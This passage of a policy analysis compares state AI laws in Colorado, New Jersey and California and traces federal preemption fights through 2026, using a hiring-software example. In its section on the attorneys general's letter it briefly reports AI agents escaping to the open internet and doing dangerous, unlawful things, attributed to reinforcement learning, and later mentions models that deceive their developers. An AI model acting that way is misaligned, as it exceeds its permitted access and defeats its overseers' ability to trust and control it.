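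Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, and the 2024 act never took effect. Its history shows how difficult such a statute is to write and defend. It provides very little evidence on whether impact assessments reduce discrimination, because no company ever had to complete one under the act. The replacement removed many of the provisions at issue, which may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. The suit was still open in June.

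### The replacement and the résumé screener

The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology" whose output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome. Legislators had to list 14 exclusions from the definition, including calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that people analyze by hand. New Jersey mostly avoids this problem because its rules apply to a practice whether or not it uses software.

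In the résumé example, the vendor would have to describe the program's intended uses, training data and known limitations to the employer. The employer would have to notify applicants that it uses such a program, which it could do with a prominent link on its careers page. Within 30 days of the decision, it would also have to give each of the 680 rejected applicants a plain-language explanation of the decision and the program's role in it. An applicant could ask for the program's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used, and could correct a wrong graduation date but not her score.

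She could also ask for a review by a trained person with the power to overrule the program, which the employer would have to provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". If half of the 680 asked and each review took ten minutes, the employer would spend about 57 hours on them. An employer who bought the program to avoid reading résumés will be tempted to call that unreasonable. The act leaves it to the attorney general to clarify the duty by rule.

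A rejected woman would learn from this that a program was involved in her rejection, but not that men passed at 40% and women at 24%. Finding that disparity requires comparing all 1,000 applicants. The 2024 act came closer to requiring that comparison, through its impact assessments and its duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. The new act keeps the duties to inform individuals, but ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* confirms that it drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, which were the most likely to expose a pattern.

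The three approaches to the screener compare as follows.

| | Colorado 2024 act (never in force) | Colorado 2026 act (from January 2027) | New Jersey rules (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a program is in use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explanation after rejection | Yes | Yes, within 30 days | No |
| Human review | In some cases | If commercially reasonable | No |
| Impact assessment | Yes, every year | No | No, but testing may count as evidence |
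| Unequal effect without intent | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | Left to existing discrimination law | Unlawful unless justified |

Some of the new act duplicates older law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the act's notice and correction rights to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. A lender's federal notice of loan denial can also satisfy the Colorado duty if it contains the information the act requires. In hiring, the notice and the explanation are mostly new. The act does not change existing bans on discrimination and false advertising. It also provides that compliance is no defense to a claim under another law, which addresses the worry that companies would use their compliance paperwork to avoid liability.

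The act is clearer than general law on vendors' liability. Under the act, a developer may be liable under the state's discrimination laws if a customer used the program as the developer intended, and courts must divide fault between the two. A contract cannot shift either company's share to the other. Judge Lin had to interpret the word "agent" to reach a similar result in the Workday case, and another judge might not follow her.

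Enforcement is the act's weak point. Only the attorney general can enforce its new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Before suing, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for fiscal year 2026–27, when the act will be in force for six months, and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act makes the state less dependent on chance discoveries, but someone still has to read the notices and identify companies that fail to send them.

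Weiser has until 1 January to adopt the required rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* records a first draft in August, and his department issued a revision in October. The revision's cover letter said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this approach "gives businesses nothing concrete to plan against" and asked for at least twelve months after final rules. The complaint is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's advice to Virginia to rely on existing laws first, because UDAP enforcement leaves just as much to an attorney general's discretion. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked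 for stronger rules in the same round of comments.

### New Jersey's rules

New Jersey instead used regulations to clarify an old law. State officials stressed that the rules "do not create additional liability", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025). InsiderNJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (2025) describes how the rules apply the existing test to online application tools and to software that analyzes applicants' faces.

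The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights proposed its rules in June 2024, and they took effect 18 months later. Polis had signed Colorado's first act a few weeks before that proposal, and by January 2027 Colorado will have waited more than 31 months for any version of it to apply. The comparison slightly favors New Jersey, because restating an accepted test is easier than creating duties. But an agency that interprets an old statute has to stay within it, which is why the Division turned down the request for notice requirements. The rules define a New Jersey applicant's claim more clearly but don't make it easier for her to find out that she has one.

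California is adding notice requirements through privacy law, in new regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act that also start on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's act. California requires a more detailed notice before use, including information on how the system works. But its rules cover only systems that make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, and only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. Colorado's act has no size limit and includes nonprofits. California's rules are still AI-specific in substance, because their duties depend on the use of automated technology, but the legislature did not need to pass a separate AI act to create them.

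### What courts have done to AI statutes

Many AI products generate text or images, so a statute about AI can easily end up regulating speech, as California's laws on election deepfakes did. Bonta's advisory listed AB 2655, a 2024 law that made large platforms remove or label deceptive AI content about elections. In August 2025 federal judge John Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. Later that month he struck down a companion law, AB 2839, which restricted people from distributing such content around elections. He held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment because it restricted speech based on its content and went further than necessary.

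In an earlier order, Mendez pointed out that people harmed by a deepfake could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. Existing law thus supports the constitutional case against a new statute, because the state has more trouble justifying the statute if an old remedy restricts less speech. The argument works best against bans on content. A false claim about a product's accuracy is commercial speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect, so the advisories' main charges are much less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

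A challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" has gone differently. The law bans using AI to create realistic nude images of people from other pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. It was due to take effect on 1 August 2026. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. The court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. The refusal reveals little about whether the ban is constitutional, much as the Colorado order revealed little about the 2024 act.

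### The federal guidance behind the advisories

General law has also lost some federal support. The advisories cite federal documents, and the Trump administration has withdrawn some federal guidance on AI and discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025, the same month that New Jersey and California published their advisories. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that May. The Justice Department later ended disparate-impact liability under its civil rights regulations for recipients of federal money. That rule concerns Title VI, although Jackson Lewis describes it as covering Title VII, the federal employment law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself in 1991, so an agency cannot repeal it there.

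The states' reasoning mostly still holds. New Jersey's three-step test comes from the state's own supreme court, as Morgan Lewis explains, and Massachusetts cited its own courts for the rule on practices that discriminate in operation. A lender's duty to give reasons is in the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it doesn't depend on the bureau's circulars about algorithms. Chapter 93A is more vulnerable, because Massachusetts judges applying it are to be guided by the Federal Trade Commission's reading of the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. If the commission took a narrower view of deception by AI companies, a defendant in Boston could cite it. The state's own regulations on misrepresentation and warranties would remain in force.

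### The attorneys general ask Congress to act

Attorneys general from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa sent Congress a letter on 24 September 2026 asking it to regulate the AI industry immediately. The signers included the attorneys general of all four advisory states and of Virginia, whose attorney general signed 18 months after Youngkin's veto. The letter went to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

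Their main reason was the series of incidents that began with Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta had since acknowledged that their agents had reached the open internet and done dangerous and unlawful things. The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers reward a model for reaching a goal and penalize it for failing. They argued that this method teaches models to take reckless measures to finish a task, and that the industry had known this for years.

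In their letter, the attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks. They wanted the government to run incident response and publish its findings so that other companies could learn from each failure. They also wanted safety decisions to rest with experienced leaders "unburdened by profit maximization", and governments to cooperate to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence. States would keep their own laws and enforce the federal ones. The demands their offices published don't specify who would appoint those leaders or what pace would be slow enough.

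The letter is consistent with the advisories. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026), the attorneys general say they are working to hold AI labs "accountable under existing state laws" but that federal oversight is "urgently needed to prevent future disasters". Arizona's attorney general signed the letter and, 20 days later, sued OpenAI under existing consumer-protection law.

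The letter is harder to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. Campbell and Bonta, who had told businesses that the old laws apply to AI, now told Congress that those laws would not prevent the worst outcomes. Anyone who cites their advisories as proof that new statutes are unnecessary has to explain why they signed the letter. But it gives little support to a statute like Colorado's, because the letter's demands are about dangerous models and the companies that build them, and none deals specifically with hiring or lending.

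## How both sides used the argument over federal preemption

The attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September 2026 wanted federal rules added to state ones. Many of them had spent the previous 16 months fighting proposals for federal preemption, which would override state AI laws with or without federal rules to replace them. Congress can preempt all state laws on a subject or only some of them, and much of the fight has been about how much a bill would preempt.

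Supporters of preemption say it would not leave AI unregulated, because fraud, discrimination and privacy laws would still apply. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said in December 2025 that preemption would not affect generally applicable state laws, meaning laws that cover conduct whatever technology is used. The advisories support this argument, because four attorneys general had told businesses in them that such laws apply to AI.

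Attorneys general reply that a loosely worded preemption clause would also block existing laws whenever a state applied them to AI. They add that even a carefully worded one would stop states from passing new laws where existing ones fall short. Congress could address the first objection with better drafting, but the force of the second depends on how many subjects it bars states from regulating.

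Supporters of preemption also argue that companies can't cope with a patchwork of state rules, but UDAP and discrimination laws are a patchwork too. Florida is using one of these laws to ask a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models. The more general law a bill preserves, the less uniformity companies get, but restricting general law for the sake of uniformity makes it harder to claim that preemption leaves no legal vacuum.

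### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to their budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed such laws, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress* points out, but would have had little reason to.

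The moratorium exempted requirements under a generally applicable law if the state imposed them in the same way on comparable systems that don't use AI. Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI* concluded that the moratorium did not appear intended to affect neutral laws such as UDAP statutes and general privacy laws.

Forty attorneys general objected on 16 May, arguing that a broad moratorium was "irresponsible" while Congress itself failed to act (Insurance Journal, 2025). Virginia's Republican attorney general signed the objection less than two months after Youngkin had vetoed the state's AI bill, partly on the grounds that existing law already protected people. Bonta also signed, and said he opposed any effort to stop states from "developing and enforcing common-sense regulation".

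The letter defended both new statutes and parts of older ones. Kelley Drye reports a warning that the moratorium would endanger "hundreds of existing and pending state laws", some of them long-standing. Many of these laws were recent and specific to AI, such as those on deepfakes and AI-generated explicit images. The attorneys general also worried about general privacy statutes, which often let people opt out of certain automated decisions, as Oregon's does for profiling. Oregon's opt-out right is part of a general law but applies specifically to automation, so it might well have failed the "same manner" test.

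The letter thus gave good grounds for thinking that the moratorium would block parts of privacy law. The evidence that fraud and discrimination laws were at risk was weaker. The Senate Commerce Committee press release, which made the opponents' case, listed the kinds of law the moratorium would block but did not mention fraud or discrimination laws.

At the press conference covered in that release, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, focused on the laws states would be unable to enforce. He said a ten-year moratorium would leave the country "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech". Washington's Democratic attorney general, Nick Brown, said states needed freedom to find new ways to protect children. Both objections would still apply even if Congress worded an exception for general law well.

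### The Senate compromise

At the end of June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn proposed a compromise to save the moratorium. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted generally applicable laws, naming UDAP laws among the examples. But the exemption applied only to laws that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

This condition best supports the attorneys general's fear about the old laws. Under the House text, a general law survived if the state applied it equally. Under the compromise, the burden it imposed also had to be light enough, but the senators didn't define how light. Suppose Massachusetts had accused a lender of using a discriminatory model. The lender could have argued that testing the model cost far more than supervising loan officers, and a court would have had to settle that argument before deciding whether the lender had discriminated.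 Any AI company that a state sued under an old law could have tried the same defense.

Blackburn dropped the compromise within about a day. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Senators' support for state AI laws was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the provision was clearly going to lose. But the vote does show that the moratorium's supporters had failed to find wording their own side would stay behind.

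### The letter of 36 and the executive order

That autumn, Republican leaders revived the idea and considered adding it to the annual defense bill. On 25 November 2025, 36 attorneys general urged Congress to reject any such moratorium. New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah led the effort, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). The signers included the attorneys general of all four advisory states, three territories and the District of Columbia, as well as those of Arizona, Idaho and Kansas, three states that would sue OpenAI a year later.

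Like the May letter, this one mostly defended recent statutes. The National Association of Attorneys General lists laws on deepfakes, rent-setting software, spam calls and disclosure of AI interactions. It adds that most of the twenty states with comprehensive privacy laws require risk assessments for high-risk automated decisions. One item, on deceptive practices aimed at voters and consumers, could cover both old and new laws. The attorneys general had reason to emphasize recent statutes, since a moratorium would affect those first, but the emphasis also suggests that they thought these statutes worth keeping.

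After Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

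The order also directed officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was not to preempt state laws on child safety, most data-center infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions do not limit the task force.

Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The order does not displace any state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, and it has had little success so far. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 act, but the state replaced the act before any court decided whether it was constitutional.

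The Federal Trade Commission joined the effort in July 2026, when it agreed by a 2–0 vote to put a draft policy statement on AI out for public comment. The statement treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means that a court finds that a state law conflicts with federal law, even though Congress never expressly overrode the state law. EPIC told the commission that it has no authority to preempt state law.

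The commission enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so under its theory an old general law would override new AI statutes. The theory could extend to state discrimination laws. Trump objected in his order that Colorado's act might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. An employer could make the same objection when New Jersey applies its disparate-impact rules to hiring software, even though those rules also cover human recruiters. No court has accepted this reasoning, but it is a bigger threat to general law than the bills members of Congress proposed in 2026.

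### The 2026 bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would, for three years, bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists exceptions for laws of general applicability, common-law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI. It does not limit any of these exceptions based on the burden a state law imposes.

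In return, Congress would require frontier developers to disclose risks, undergo audits and report incidents. The two sponsors argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, objected that the draft would turn the floor set by state laws "into a federal ceiling".

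Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law on disclosing training data. How much further it would go depends on what counts as "development". The draft defines this as what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe or capable enough to deploy. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws don't separate development neatly from deployment. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questions where one ends and the other begins.

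Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the most detailed reading of the draft. He calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks its preemption clause would make it harmful overall. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no direct precedent. Bullock expects them to ask what a state law does, regardless of its label. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked "as a command to slaughterhouses", which only the federal government could regulate.

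By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption by rewriting a rule about training as a rule about sales. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's 2026 act and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He is less sure about chatbot laws that apply to operators but effectively require a company to retrain its model. Other commentators think the draft would override only the three frontier-safety laws and similar future ones. Bullock replies that the sponsors should amend the draft to say so if that is what they intend.

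The next version was considerably narrower. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

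The exceptions preserve:

- generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers"
- laws on the use or deployment of AI, including consumer-protection, civil-rights and privacy laws, if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over building, training, evaluating or releasing models
- laws that protect minors from harmful uses of AI
- rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI

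The ban itself has no three-year limit. The bill doesn't define "new", so California could argue that SB 53, which is already in force, imposes no new obligation, although the sponsors presumably want to replace that law. The reporting clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to frontier models or catastrophic harm. A chatbot company that builds its own model might use the clause to resist Colorado's duty to report referrals to crisis services. The exception for minors would protect only part of that duty.

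Attorneys general would gain something from either version, because they could opt in to receive federal incident reports.

### The résumé screener under the four texts

In the earlier example, a vendor sells a hiring program as "free from bias", and an employer using it passes 40% of men and 24% of women. The table gives the most likely result for each state claim or duty under each federal text, assuming all the state laws involved had been in force.

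| State claim or duty | House moratorium, May 2025 | Senate compromise, June 2025 | Discussion draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor: untested "free from bias" claim | Survives | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
| Vendor: program fails in real use | Unclear | Unclear | Probably survives | Survives |
| Employer: unequal pass rates | Probably survives | Unclear | Survives | Survives |
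| Vendor: describe training data and limits (Colorado) | Blocked | Blocked | Probably blocked | Survives |
| Employer: notify applicants and explain rejections (Colorado) | Blocked | Blocked | Probably survives | Survives |

The false-advertising claim is the safest from preemption, since a company that sold paper aptitude tests as unbiased without checking them would break the same law. Even under the Senate's burden condition, the vendor could avoid the cost of testing by not advertising its product as unbiased.

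The claim about real-world failure is less secure. It rests on ordinary warranty law, but Campbell's office used that law to derive a standard written for AI systems. Under the House moratorium, the vendor would argue that Massachusetts was holding AI to a performance standard it did not apply to comparable products. The state would answer that a paper test would be just as unfit for sale if it worked only on the group it was tried on. The moratorium's wording doesn't settle who is right.

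New Jersey applies the same disparate-impact test to software, interviews and height requirements, so the claim against the employer should meet the House's condition of equal treatment. The Senate compromise would have let the employer argue that looking for a less discriminatory setting after every software update was a disproportionate burden. New Jersey could make a good reply: the employer already has a result for each of the 1,000 applicants and can compare them more easily than it could review 1,000 interviews. But a judge would have to decide that point before considering the gap between men and women.

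A discrimination claim against the vendor, on a theory like the one in the Workday case, should also survive both 2026 bills, because it rests on general law. It is less clear whether a private suit could continue under the House moratorium, which barred *states* from enforcing their laws. That bar may or may not cover a state court hearing an applicant's case.

Colorado's duties apply because a decision uses automated technology, so the 2025 texts would have blocked them. The June 2026 draft would divide them, because the vendor's description of its training data concerns development and the employer's notices concern use. Bullock treats the Colorado act as a whole, but the draft's exception for deployment gives the notices a better chance of surviving preemption than his conclusion suggests.

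The June draft would also limit new state laws. General law does not require anyone to test a hiring program for bias. Under the draft, a state could not require vendors to test before they sell, because testing before deployment counts as development, but it could require employers to test the program once they are using it. The FRONTIER Act would allow both requirements, because bias in hiring falls outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

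### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption". A federal floor would override state laws weaker than the federal bill and leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast. Another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would also set a floor, according to its outline.

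A federal floor largely meets the attorneys general's objection that preemption stops states from filling gaps. But it requires deciding which law is more protective, which can be difficult. New York gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, while the June draft generally allowed 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum notes, however, that the draft defined such incidents more broadly in one respect, because it did not require actual harm, and more narrowly in another, because it left out models that deceive their developers. If a court had to compare the two laws as wholes, New York could lose its shorter deadline, whereas a duty-by-duty comparison would hold developers to the stricter requirement on each point. The revised bill needs to specify which comparison applies.

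In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, over a duty of care for AI developers and a federal power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, says the draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could check whether it would leave in force state laws that aren't specific to AI.

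In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A federal minimum that let California and New York keep stricter rules would not meet that request, and Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws, and states could still enforce their general laws and their AI statutes unless a court stopped them.
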